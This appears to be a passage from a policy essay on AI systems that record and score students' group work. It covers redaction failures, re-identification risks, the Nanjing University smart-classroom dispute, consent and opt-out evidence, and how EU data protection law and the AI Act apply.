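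Written contributions carry similar clues. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Siyan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who already had other forum posts by every student and ranked the students by how likely each was to have written a given post. Having a language model rewrite the posts made the true author harder to pick out in all three kinds of attack they tried, but the researchers offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

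Timing can identify students even when no words are recorded. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *The Third-Party Access Effect*, studied a semester of e-book logs from 752 Japanese secondary pupils, with names replaced by codes. Knowing four moments when a pupil was active, each to the nearest minute, was enough to single out 91 per cent of them. Rounding the times to whole days protected nearly all of these pupils. It did not protect several students in a 51-person university module, whose patterns were distinctive because they didn't open the material every day. These logs recorded individual reading, and a unique record identifies a pupil only to someone who knows the four moments, but in group work teammates know them because they were there.

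Language models with web search have made it easier to identify people from transcripts. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports a test on 1,250 anonymised interviews with adults about their work, in which a model named a candidate with high confidence for 124 of them (10 per cent) on a first pass. Some of those candidates may be wrong, since different runs can produce different people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a similar agent correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection and got two wrong. In a separate test it identified 226 of 338 targets, with 25 errors. Scientists describe projects they have also published, but a 13-year-old discussing fractions says little that a web search could match, so the likelier threat to school pupils is someone who already knows the class.

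### How many names does redaction miss?

A school first has to remove names from its records, and software does this imperfectly. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, checked 1,000 tutoring sessions that a company had already cleaned with Presidio, a widely used redaction tool from Microsoft. The tool had missed 159 names. It could catch "hey Olivia" but miss "hey olivia", which is how many students type. It also wrongly removed text from 65 per cent of the 4,648 messages it changed, often because it mistook a number in a calculation for a date or an ID. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to find these errors, with people checking a sample of its work, so it may have missed others.

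Zhang and colleagues built a better tool. Two small models mark everything that might be an identifier, and a larger one then decides from the context whether to remove it. This matters in lessons, where "Riemann" may be a student or a method of finding areas. The researchers tested it on maths tutoring from two platforms, and on a harder set of dialogues in which students' names appeared alongside names from the lesson. The table gives the percentage of identifiers that each system found:

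| System | Platform A | Platform B | Harder set, A | Harder set, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage tool | 97.8 | 97.7 | 89.2 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 77.0 | 38.9 | 100 | 93.9 |
| Presidio | 82.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 88.3 |

Even at 97.7 per cent, the tool would miss about 33 private details in the 100 test dialogues from Platform B, or one for every three lessons, if each of the 1,445 turns containing such details held only one. The scoring also counted a partly found name as found, so a surname could remain in the transcript. These dialogues were one-to-one tutoring, and students in a group call each other by name more often. If a speech recogniser misspells an unusual name, the redaction tool may miss it, though anyone in the class could still recognise it.

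### From feedback to other uses

The easiest reuse is turning feedback into a grade, because the software doesn't have to change. Someone only has to give the score a weight, as Breakout Learning's rubrics already do by default.

Research is the best-documented reuse. Siyan and colleagues drew one of their datasets from more than four million forum posts, covering 15 terms, on the learning platform of a large American public university. They narrowed these to 10,074 academic questions by more than 7,000 students, sending about 25,000 posts to one OpenAI model for sorting and using another to strip out course content. An ethics board approved the project, and the researchers didn't publish this dataset. The reuse was fairly careful, but the students had written the posts to get help with their courses, and the researchers used them to study how to disguise student writing.

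The company that shared the tutoring sessions checked by Zhou and colleagues believed its software had removed the private details. The software had missed 159 names, which reached outsiders before anyone noticed.

It is much less clear whether vendors train their own models on recordings of group work, and there seems to be no confirmed public case. They have a good reason to want to, because speech recognisers improve when developers retrain them on children's speech. The reuse that many parents would object to might therefore also help the students whom the software currently misunderstands. Keeping the audio at school would reduce the risk, but the experiment on federated training suggests that some would remain.

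Recordings of group work also capture staff. When a teacher stops at a table to help, the group's transcript includes what the teacher says, and software can already count how often a tutor presses students to explain their reasoning. Such counts can be used by a coach to help a tutor improve or by a manager to decide whose contract to renew. A dispute at Nanjing University in China involved both the monitoring of students and the inspection of teaching.

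### Nanjing University, November 2026

In a case involving whole classes rather than small groups, Nanjing University upgraded 113 shared classrooms on its Xianlin campus over the summer of 2026, under a contract worth about 31.5 million yuan. According to Wang (2026), in *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议*, a report for the Chinese news site The Paper, students were then told that the smart classroom system would record attendance in certain teachers' courses for a week. A teacher told a class chat group that attendance would directly affect marks and might even lead to a student's exam result being cancelled. Some students complained to reporters that the university had not asked for their consent.

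China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) describes a screenshot, then circulating online, that shows three camera views of a lecture hall above a row of figures: 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late, an attendance rate of 59.75 per cent and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63 per cent. The heads-up rate is the share of students with their heads raised, or 88 of the 95 present. The site also says the new system could reportedly track whether instructors were standing, sitting or walking about, and flag "sensitive words" in class discussion.

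The blogger Ye Kefei, translated by China Digital Times, criticized the measure, arguing that a student looking down may be reading the textbook while one looking up is daydreaming. Ye also argued that students would start pretending to pay attention for the camera. Another writer accepted that attendance could improve but objected to imposing surveillance without consulting students and staff.

The university replied on 4 November. Its statement, which China Science and Technology Network's *南京大学发布情况说明* (2026) reprints, makes these points:

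- Claims that attendance would count towards students' marks were untrue. The university planned a trial of automatic attendance counts to inform teaching reform and course development.
- Without authorisation, the system does not collect facial or other biometric data in teaching, or carry out face recognition.
- The system no longer counts the heads-up rate, because students now learn in more varied ways.
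- The screenshot came from the Suzhou campus in May, where someone had taken it during online supervision of teaching.

Jimu News's commentary *南大启用智慧教室引争议，使用边界到底在哪里* (2026) asks whether "no longer" in the reply means that the system had been counting raised heads until then. The reply also doesn't explain whose authorisation would allow face recognition, or whether the teacher's message was a fake or a misunderstanding. Its explanation of the screenshot is awkward too, since it means that a view of a class, opened for inspecting teaching, ended up on social media because one person captured a screen.

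The tender documents prolonged the argument. Time Weekly's *南大智慧教室不采集人脸，“以学生为本”别等花完3152万元才说* (2026) found the word "face" in them eight times and "heads-up rate" three times. The purchase included 115 media units with built-in face recognition and heads-up counting, at 7,000 yuan each. The newspaper asks why the university bought functions that it says it doesn't use, and who can turn them on. China's official platform for correcting rumours about education took the university's side. Its article *智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026) reasonably warns against treating an option in a tender as a function in daily use, but also says that universities should tell staff and students what a system can do, and what the data is for, before they install it. Nanjing had not done this, and students were relying on a screenshot from another campus.

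Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reports that several Chinese universities, not only Nanjing, already use such systems to count raised heads, attendance and occupied front-row seats. Time Weekly describes earlier disputes over cameras at two other universities. The cameras at China Pharmaceutical University in 2019 were meant to monitor attendance and discipline, and those at Nanchang University in 2024 were meant to catch students sleeping or using their phones.

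### Do students talk differently when they are recorded?

Many people expect recording to make students more guarded. *Will smart glasses make it too risky to speak up in class?* (Luckhurst and Phelan, 2026, *Times Higher Education*) examines the fear that students will stop trying out ideas in seminars if a classmate's glasses may be filming. An opinion article in the same magazine adds that a raised phone at least gives people the chance to object. These worries are reasonable, but neither article measures how much students say.

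Ito and colleagues asked 19 Japanese undergraduates whether they would let outside researchers have their e-book data, and how sharing it would affect their use of the system. Most agreed to share it with their names attached, but five said they would then behave differently. One wrote, "I would keep the material open so I look studying it". Another expected to take fewer notes, because "I don't want to show off my lack of knowledge". After the researchers explained that codes would replace the names, nobody predicted such changes. When they then explained how easily someone could still identify a student, five had second thoughts about sharing.

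These are 19 people's predictions about reading software, but they suggest that a student who hasn't understood something, and doesn't want that recorded, might go quiet in a recorded group. That student's questions are also the ones a teacher would most like to hear. Students who have social anxiety, or who expect the speech recogniser to garble their accent, may have other reasons to say less. No one appears to have tested any of this in group work.

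Students notice the equipment. In the Stanford study of maths groups, talk about the microphones or the researchers was one of the seven most common labels in the four students' conversations. It is hard to find out what they would have said otherwise, because a researcher can't transcribe a group without recording it. A school could instead record every group, tell only some of them that the recording counts towards a grade, and compare how often students ask questions or admit confusion. This would measure the effect of grading, but not of the microphone.

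There is firmer evidence from outside education that people sometimes change their behavior when they believe someone is watching. Ito and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found a significant drop in visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after the public learned how much the American government was monitoring online. Classroom talk may be different, since students already speak in front of a teacher and their classmates.

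### What supporters promise

Nanjing University says that its classrooms allow live streaming between campuses and let students rewatch lectures. Both are useful, and neither requires counting how many students have their heads up. Beijing Youth Daily's *智慧教室不能沦为课堂监控工具* (2026) describes more ambitious aims for teachers, who could see in real time how well a class is following, spend less time on routine administration, and judge students on a term's work instead of one or two exams. The newspaper supports these aims but says that many universities have settled for policing attendance and posture, which is easier than changing how they teach. It offers no evidence that the systems improve learning. The case for group-work software is not much stronger, since Breakout Learning's comparison of midterm results is weak evidence.

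Supporters have better evidence that the recordings are useful for research, since developers need them to improve speech recognition and privacy software. After training on 1,105 real tutoring dialogues, Zhang and colleagues' tool could find nearly 98 per cent of identifiers. People first had to read and mark those dialogues by hand, including the private details.

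## Can a student in a group give or refuse consent?

Researchers normally ask students for permission before recording group work. A school can also ask before it uses a monitoring system in ordinary lessons, although it may have other legal grounds for recording. A student's agreement is valid consent only if the student has the relevant information, understands it and is free to refuse.

All three conditions are harder to meet when the person asking for consent also gives the marks. A teacher who has chosen a system will probably describe its benefits first, and may have only two minutes before the lesson to explain it. A student who doesn't understand the explanation may not want to admit this to the person who grades them. A student who wants to refuse can't check whether refusing will affect their participation mark, even if the teacher promises that it won't.

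*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) describes a university course in which students who didn't want researchers to use their data sent a form to a student outside the teaching staff, though the instructor supervised that student's work. The instructor would learn who had refused only after submitting the grades. This kept refusals out of the marking, but the invitation still came from the instructor. The course also used opt-out consent, which allows data collection unless the student objects, rather than opt-in consent, which requires the student to agree first.

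With children, researchers usually need a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement. The middle-school students whom Southwell and colleagues recorded had consented, as had their parents. A parent may know what the form says but isn't in the room, and the child may not dare to say no to a teacher. A parent can also decide only for their own child, although a microphone on the table records the whole group. If either parent or child can refuse, and each does so 5 per cent of the time, independently, the school will lack full permission for about 10 per cent of children. The studies of consent below all involved university students, so they provide little evidence about how parents decide.

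### Three years of asking in a nursing course

The Monash team tried different ways of asking for consent over three years in the mock ward. *Lessons Learnt from a Multimodal Learning Analytics Deployment In-the-wild* (Martinez-Maldonado, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) covers the first two years, when students had to opt in. In 2021, 261 of the 461 enrolled students consented (57 per cent), and in 2022, 138 of 358 did (39 per cent). The rate among students who could have worn the sensors was probably higher in both years, because only eight of the 10 to 15 students in a typical class took part in the two simulations.

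The teachers and researchers had several explanations for the drop. In 2021, they had handed out paper forms in class. In 2022, they sent an online form and a video beforehand, and students often don't open material sent before class. They also thought students were more burnt out in the second year. The teachers then went back to having a researcher speak for a minute or two at the start of the lesson, when students could ask questions. Nobody compared the methods under controlled conditions, so it isn't clear how much the change in method mattered.

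The researchers also struggled to decide how much to explain to students. One reported that detailed explanations of the technology led fewer students to take part, while simple ones led several to withdraw later. This researcher suggested replacing "multimodal data" with "audio, position and health data". With that wording, students would at least know what the sensors collected.

Students who had agreed didn't always know what they had agreed to. The researchers interviewed 20 students after the first year. All of them remembered the wristband, microphone and positioning sensor, but only two realised that cameras had filmed them. Video is routine in these simulations, which may be why the others overlooked it.

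By 2023, the system had become part of every class, and the teachers asked for opt-out consent. The researchers recorded everyone and, straight after each session, deleted the data of students who had opted out. With this change, a student could keep their data out of the research but could not avoid being recorded.

### What 14 nursing students thought

A week after that year's exercise, Jin and colleagues interviewed 14 students from the 60 teams over Zoom and showed them their own charts. Twelve of the students were women. These interviews were opt-in, and each student received a $40 voucher.

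Six students thought the charts represented their team fairly, four thought they didn't, and four found them somewhat fair. Those who approved said the charts matched what they remembered. The critics pointed to things the sensors had missed or misread. One student had spent time talking to an actor playing a patient's relative, whom the system didn't track, so the map made the team look idle. Another noted that a nurse who took a long time to get to the point would get a bigger circle.

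Eight students thought it unfair to grade them by the charts, five would accept it under certain conditions, and only one would accept it without any. One of the eight feared that a marker would assume the student with the largest circle deserved the highest grade. The students suggested adding video and audio, repeating the exercise several times, and rotating the roles so that nobody's grade depended on having a quiet role once.

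Their views on access depended on who would be looking:

| Who might see the data | Students in favour, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Other teachers | 13 |
| The whole class | 12 |
| The unit coordinator | 10 |
| Students in other classes | 6 |
| University administrators | 3 |

Some students wanted different rules for different kinds of data. One would let only a few teaching staff see the video and audio, and would limit everyone else to anonymous charts. Another would show even the staff only the charts, because they might otherwise judge a student on a bad day.

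The students also worried about misuse. One recalled teachers showing a former student's video in class, where others criticised it. Another feared that someone could use their face and voice to make an AI imitation. Several thought an employer might see a poor performance and hold it against them, and one pointed out that the students hadn't known anyone would judge them this way. This fear is more serious because the nursing students were learning in a setting meant to let them make mistakes safely.

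Most of the students could name the equipment but had to guess what happened to the data. Some thought the cameras produced the ward map, but it came from the positioning sensors and microphones. One thought researchers coloured in the map's hexagons by hand. All but one of the students wanted to know more.

All 14 students knew about the explanatory statement and the right to opt out. Only five said they had read the whole statement, which was just over two pages long, and one of them admitted to skimming it. Even so, 11 students preferred opt-out consent, mainly because it took less effort and would bring in more participants. The other three preferred opt-in because it gave them more control or made it clearer that they were joining a study.

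This majority is weak evidence that students in general are happy with opt-out consent. The interviews used the students' own data, which excluded anyone who had opted out, and the interviewees were volunteers. One supporter of opt-out said they probably wouldn't have taken part if they had needed to opt in. That student had no objection to the study, but opt-out consent can count this kind of indifference as agreement. Another student didn't understand that the simulation and the research were separate until staff handed over the headset and sensor bag just before the start.

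### One refusal in a group of four

A single refusal affects everyone at the table. Suppose that each student refuses with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that a group of n students contains at least one refuser is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a refusal rate of 10 per cent and groups of four, this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. The figure rises steeply with the size of the group:

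| Refusal rate | Pairs | Groups of four | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| 20% | 36% | 59% | 74% |

Students don't decide independently. If four students in a class of 40 refuse, they could be friends who sit together in one of the ten groups, or they could be spread over four groups. A teacher can deal with the affected groups in three ways, each of which disadvantages the student who refused.

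The simplest way to handle a refusal is not to record the group at all. The course with the sealed opt-out forms asked a team to record its discussion only if every member consented. This keeps the refuser from being recorded, but the teammates lose their feedback and know that at least one of the four refused. If 10 per cent of students refuse, each member of an unrecorded group has a 29 per cent chance of being a refuser (0.1 / 0.344). A teacher who notices which groups aren't recording can make the same calculation, so the sealed forms lose part of their protection.

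Muting one microphone lets the teammates keep their data. However, the cheap headsets that the Monash team used in 2021, at about $17 a pair, easily picked up nearby voices. The researchers solved this with headsets costing about $300. If the group shares one microphone, the software has to recognise the refuser's voice in order to delete it, which may mean taking a voiceprint from the one student who didn't want to be recorded. (It could instead discard every voice that it doesn't recognise, and would then lose some of the teammates' words too.)

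The refuser then disappears from the charts, which inflates the teammates' shares of the talk just as deleting a student's figure afterwards does. A teacher who forgets about the muted microphone may think that the fourth student said nothing. A similar chart at Monash confused one teacher until a student pointed out that it covered only three team members. Another student said she couldn't judge her own communication because she had mostly talked to a nurse whose data was missing. The teachers could still use such charts, but had to explain what a complete one would have looked like.

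Regrouping the students reduces the number of affected groups the most. In the class of 40, the teacher could put all four refusers at one table and record the other nine. But the refusers would then have to work with each other instead of the groupmates they would otherwise have had. That could be hard on someone like Destiny, who found it much easier to sit beside a person she knew. The whole class would also see who had refused, and if refusal is more common in one ethnic group, regrouping would partly sort the class by ethnicity. The teacher would also need the refusers' names before the lesson, so the names couldn't stay sealed until after grading.

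### Who says no, and who says nothing

The best evidence on who consents comes from learning analytics in general, not group work. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Students’ Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, emailed 4,000 students at the University of Michigan to ask whether the university could use their educational data. The email didn't say that the question was hypothetical. Half of the students got an opt-in version and half an opt-out version. Only 272 students answered, and 72 per cent of them agreed. At that rate, nearly three-quarters of groups of four would include at least one student who refused.

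Women answered more often than men (8.3 versus 5.3 per cent), and White students more often than Black students (8.8 versus 4.1 per cent). Among those who answered, the researchers found no significant difference in consent by gender or ethnicity. But only 28 Black students answered, and 17 of them agreed, so the true rate of agreement among Black students could plausibly be from about 42 to 76 per cent.

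Since 93 per cent of students didn't answer, the default matters far more than the answers. The next table uses the study's counts to work out whose data the university would have under each rule:

| Group | Emails sent | Said yes | Said no | Data available if silence means no | Data available if silence means yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,108 | 71 | 27 | 6.4% | 97.6% |
| Asian | 1,104 | 57 | 15 | 5.2% | 98.6% |
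| Hispanic | 1,104 | 52 | 22 | 4.7% | 98.0% |
| Black | 684 | 17 | 11 | 2.5% | 98.4% |

If the university treats students who don't reply as refusing, a White student is about 2.6 times as likely as a Black student to be in the data. If it treats them as consenting, the difference almost vanishes, but only because the data then includes more than 600 Black students who never replied. They may have distrusted the university or simply ignored an email.

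The wording may also have affected how many students refused. Among those who answered, 33 per cent refused under the opt-out version and 22 per cent under the opt-in version. Li and colleagues report that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), but their counts give a p-value of about 0.04 or 0.05, depending on the test. Some of the extra refusals may have been mistakes. One student said in the follow-up survey that they had clicked "yes" thinking it meant opting in, when it meant opting out. The researchers corrected the answers of two people who picked the wrong option, but they couldn't check the 153 who clicked a link and didn't finish the survey.

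Among the 119 students who finished the survey, the odds of consenting more than doubled with each extra point of trust in the university on a seven-point scale, and tripled with each point of comfort with instructors using the data. One student who refused doubted that the university would use the data "in a way that won't hurt marginalized students". Black students reported less trust than White students on average, but only ten Black students completed the survey, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

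The title of the University of Michigan School of Information's *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (2021) overstates the data. The study didn't find that women or Black students refused significantly more often. Black students were less likely to answer at all, but women were more likely to answer than men.

### What missing students do to a fairness test

Li, Brooks and Schaub (2019), in *The Impact of Student Opt-Out on Educational Predictive Models*, found that opt-outs can affect how well a model predicts results for different groups of students. Ito and colleagues later had language models write analyses that related students' study habits to other features of their activity logs, then calculated the fewest opt-outs that would reverse a result or change whether it was statistically significant. For many of the results, fewer than 10 per cent of students were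 enough. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the most influential students are the ones who leave. The logs also came from individual study, not group work.

Refusals also make it harder to find out whether a system treats groups equally. Suppose a school checks one remark from each of 500 students, 400 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. The software labels 85 per cent of the majority's remarks correctly and 75 per cent of the minority's. The margin of error on this 10-point gap is:

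1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.09

The gap is slightly larger than the 9-point margin, so the school can conclude that the gap is probably real. If 10 per cent of the majority and half of the minority refuse, 360 and 50 students are left. The margin then grows to about 13 points, and the school can no longer rule out chance.

A worse problem arises if the students who refuse are those whose remarks the software labels least accurately. Suppose it labels 85 per cent of remarks correctly for the majority and for half of the minority group, but only 65 per cent for the other half, perhaps because of their accent. If that other half refuses, an audit of the remaining students finds no gap, and checking more of their remarks would not reveal one. Nobody appears to have measured this in group work, but a student who expects the software to garble their speech has a good reason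 to refuse.

Some researchers see this as an argument against easy refusal. In an opinion article for Inside Higher Ed, one of the Michigan researchers argues that rushing to offer opt-outs may hurt students, because support tools become less accurate for students similar to those who opt out, and recommends showing students how the data helps them and others. Florian Schaub, another of the researchers, told the university's School of Information that students should still have a choice, but that developers must adjust their models carefully to allow for it.

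Schaub's position is stronger for software that scores group work. The case against opting out depends on the tool helping the students it has plenty of data on, and there is little evidence yet that collaboration scores do. It also makes the students with the most reason to distrust the system responsible for fixing it. Li and colleagues recognise this danger when they discuss prompts that would urge underrepresented students to reply. They also mention paying students whose data is scarce, which would cost more but would at least put the burden on the institution.

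### Can a better procedure help?

Clearer consent forms are the obvious remedy, but they may reduce enrollment. In *Enhancing consent forms to support participant decision making*, Beardsley, Martínez Moreno and colleagues (2020) gave first-year undergraduates one of two forms for a study that used multimodal data, one written from the researchers' point of view and the other from the participants'. Students understood the two forms about equally well on a comprehension test, but significantly fewer enrolled after reading the participants' version. Perhaps that version made the consequences feel more personal without teaching students more facts. Researchers who want a large sample therefore have a motive to use the form written from their own point of view.

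Learning about risks can have a similar effect, as the Japanese students' second thoughts about sharing their e-book logs suggest. None of the 19 students Ito and colleagues surveyed had known how easily someone could identify them from coded logs, so they had agreed earlier with incomplete information.

Another proposal is to let students talk the decision over. In *Data sharing in learning analytics*, Longin, Briceno and Poquet (2025) report an experiment on sharing learning data in which students became more cautious during and after a group discussion. *Talking with peers strengthens critical awareness about sharing learner data*, from LMU, the Munich university where Longin works, presents such discussions as a way to start correcting the imbalance of power between students and institutions. Classmates may raise risks that a teacher leaves out. They may also pressure one another, and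 a student who argues against recording in front of the group can't then refuse in private.

Consent could also be adjustable, so that students choose what to share and can change their minds later. *How context and social factors influence learners’ willingness to share their data*, the Technical University of Munich's account of the same experiment, recommends this kind of "dynamic" consent instead of a form that students sign once. Separate choices make sense because people are more willing to share some data than other data. In *A decade later*, 369 participants watched videos of three learning analytics systems and were generally reluctant to share their data, especially for emotion detection and gaze tracking.

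Separate choices about audio and video would also reduce the effect of one student's refusal on the group. If 10 per cent of students refused video but only 2 per cent refused audio, a single form covering both would leave about 34 per cent of groups of four with at least one refuser. With two questions, a school would lose the video of those groups but could still record audio in 92 per cent of all groups. Letting students withdraw later is harder. A student who withdraws in the sixth week leaves behind five weeks of teammates' replies, and perhaps a grade that depended on them. None of these studies tested adjustable consent with real groups over a term.

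Jin and colleagues suggest measuring how well each student understands what they have agreed to, instead of recording just a yes or no. A school could use a short quiz to check whether students know, for example, that the cameras are on. If a student fails, the simplest answer is to explain again and record nothing until the student understands.

Students' freedom to refuse also depends on what they get instead. At Monash, teams without sensors did the same simulation but had no charts of their own to discuss afterwards. The teachers wanted to remove this difference by using the system in every class and letting students choose only whether researchers could keep the data. That would give everyone the same feedback, but it would also record people who object. One teacher also suggested keeping one or two sessions free of the technology. In a course with hundreds of students and many parallel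 classes, a student could choose such a session without explaining why. A school with one maths class per year group would have to turn the system off for everybody sometimes and make sure that nobody's grade suffered as a result.

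## What does the law require of schools and vendors?

Suppose a public school puts a microphone on every table in a class of 12- and 13-year-olds. A company's cloud service transcribes the talk, matches each voice to a stored voiceprint, labels every remark and gives each student a collaboration score out of 100. The school could show students the score as feedback or count it as 10 per cent of their term mark. European law treats these two uses very differently. In the United States, the rules depend more on who holds the recordings, how old the students are and which state they live in.

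### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including other people's opinions of them. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A label such as "off-task" is hard to distinguish from such a comment, so it is probably personal data too. Because the school decides what the system is for, the school is the "controller" and is responsible for the data. The vendor is a "processor" and may use the recordings only as the school instructs.

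Consent is a weak legal ground for a public school to record students, because students can rarely refuse an authority freely. The school can instead rely on its public task, if a law gives it that task and the recording is necessary for it. A private school can rely on its legitimate interests if the students' interests do not outweigh them, with extra weight given to the interests of children. When a school relies on either its public task or its legitimate interests, a student may object, and the school must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

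Showing that the recording is necessary will probably be the hard part. In 2020, an Amsterdam court let the University of Amsterdam use software that watched students during online exams. The university had to hold exams as part of its public task, and the pandemic had closed the exam halls. The school with the microphones would have a harder case to make, since teachers have long assessed group work without them.

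The voiceprints need a separate justification. The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify a person uniquely, with a short list of exceptions such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The prohibition covers a voiceprint that software compares with a stored sample, but not an ordinary voice recording. The school could avoid the problem by giving each student a headset or having students check into seats, as Duke does. Software that only splits a recording into "speaker A" and "speaker B" is a borderline case. It measures voices without identifying the speakers, but it differs little from a voiceprint system once a teacher adds the names.

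Regulators have already penalised schools for using biometrics, though their published cases mostly involve faces:

- In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for a trial that used face recognition to take attendance. The trial involved 22 students for three weeks, and they had consented. The authority held that the consent was invalid because the students depended on the school, and that the school could have taken attendance less intrusively.
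- In 2021, Italy's authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 over software that filmed students during exams and flagged suspicious behaviour. It found that the software processed biometric data, and it rejected the students' consent as a legal basis.
- In 2024, the British regulator reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School, under very similar British rules, for using face recognition to take canteen payments. The school had not first assessed the risks. It had also relied on opt-out consent from parents.

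The Swedish and British cases also concerned the impact assessment, a written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before any data processing likely to put people at high risk. European regulators list nine criteria for high risk and normally expect an assessment if a system meets two. The table microphone system meets at least four, because it scores people, monitors them systematically, involves children and uses new technology.

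Sending the recordings to a cloud vendor raises further legal questions. In 2022, Denmark's data protection authority stopped the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's software and laptops in its schools because the municipality hadn't properly assessed the risks. In 2024, the authority told Danish municipalities that they had no legal basis for giving Google pupils' data for Google's own purposes, such as developing its products. By the same reasoning, a school's good reason for making the table recordings wouldn't entitle the vendor to train its speech recogniser on them.

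The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The school can't necessarily avoid this rule by having a teacher enter the mark. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A teacher who copies 120 scores into a gradebook without opening a transcript is in much the same position as that lender.

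The school's better defence is that the effect is small. At a weight of 10 per cent, a student who scores 50 instead of 80 loses three marks out of 100 for the term. That may decide whether someone passes a course, but usually it won't. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate package of GDPR amendments that would also change this rule, so a school planning a system for 2027 should check which text is in force.

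### The ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's examples include a school that uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). A school that bought an attention monitor like the one tested with face and smartwatch data would therefore probably break the law. The Act exempts systems developed solely for research, so the researchers who built the tested monitor are in a different position.

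The ban applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data, which the AI Act defines more broadly than the GDPR does because the data need not identify anyone. The European Commission explains in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) that software may detect a smile or a raised voice, but using either to infer an emotion is emotion recognition. The Commission also treats an "angry attitude" as an emotion, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions because they are physical states.

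The ban does not cover text analysis. When Ximena said "Math pisses me off", software could lawfully have labelled the written sentence as frustration, but it could not lawfully have inferred frustration from her tone. Typed chat is clearly outside the ban. Transcripts are slightly less clear because the software starts from a voice, but the words contain no measurements of that voice, so transcripts seem to be outside the ban too.

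The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies other uncertainties about the ban. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, so it may not cover software that predicts from students' faces whether they will drop out, although the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering intentions too. It's also unclear whether the ban covers a tool that is mainly for transcription but can infer emotions. This matters for the table microphones, because an audio language model can transcribe speech and, if asked, comment on the speaker's mood.

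The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not general monitoring for stress or burnout, so a nursing school couldn't rely on it to track students' stress with wristbands. The Commission allows emotion recognition in role-play exercises, such as training for actors or teachers, if the results can't affect anyone's evaluation or certification. Exercises in a simulated hospital ward might also qualify if the results never affected students' grades.

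The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a use the AI Act permits can still break other laws. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority applied the GDPR and ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its recorded calls. The authority stressed that employees are in a weak position because they depend on their employer. Students depend on their school in a similar way, but there appears to be no comparable decision about a school's voice analysis.

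### When is a collaboration score "high-risk"?

The AI Act places heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list for education covers admissions, the evaluation of learning outcomes, decisions about the level of education a student can reach, and the detection of cheating in tests. A collaboration score would usually either count as an evaluation of learning outcomes or fall outside the list.

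In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, as high-risk, but not formative evaluation, which helps a student improve. Summative evaluation includes intermediate grades that count towards a final one, even if they make up only 10 per cent of it. The Commission gives learning analytics platforms that track engagement and give teachers insights as an example of systems outside the high-risk list.

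The boundary is easy to cross by accident. In *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples, the European Commission describes an assistant that reports on students' progress at the end of each unit. It exists to give feedback, but the teacher also consults the reports when deciding grades, and this makes it high-risk. Different versions of the school's system would come out as follows:

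| What the school does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Shows students their charts and discusses them | Not high-risk |
| Lets the teacher consult the charts when setting term marks | High-risk |
| Counts the score for 10 per cent of the mark | High-risk |
| Uses the score to place students in advanced or basic classes | High-risk |
| Uses counts of teachers' talk to train the teachers | Outside the education list, possibly high-risk under the employment list |
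| Estimates boredom from students' voices | Banned |
| Estimates boredom from the transcript | Not banned; the risk class depends on the use |

The Act exempts listed systems that play only a minor role, and the Commission's examples include a calculator that averages marks a student already has. The exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their performance or behaviour. A collaboration score for each student does this, so a vendor of a listed system couldn't rely on the exemption by arguing that the score is only preparation for the teacher's judgement. The profiling rule applies only to listed systems, so it doesn't help students whose scores are used only for feedback.

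The Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, so the line they draw may change. Its separate advice to teachers is vaguer. According to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*, that advice includes some systems for monitoring behaviour and tracking progress among those that may be high-risk.

Classification starts from the vendor's intended purpose. In the EU, a product like Breakout Learning's would count as a grading system whatever notice the company puts on its reports, because its rubrics feed a contribution mark by default. If a vendor sells its charts only for feedback and a school starts grading with them, the school changes the purpose and takes over the provider's legal duties. The vendor must then give the school technical documentation and explain known failures, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the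 product into a high-risk system. If the vendor did specify this, the school could have a provider's duties without the vendor's knowledge of how the system works.

### The duties, and when they start

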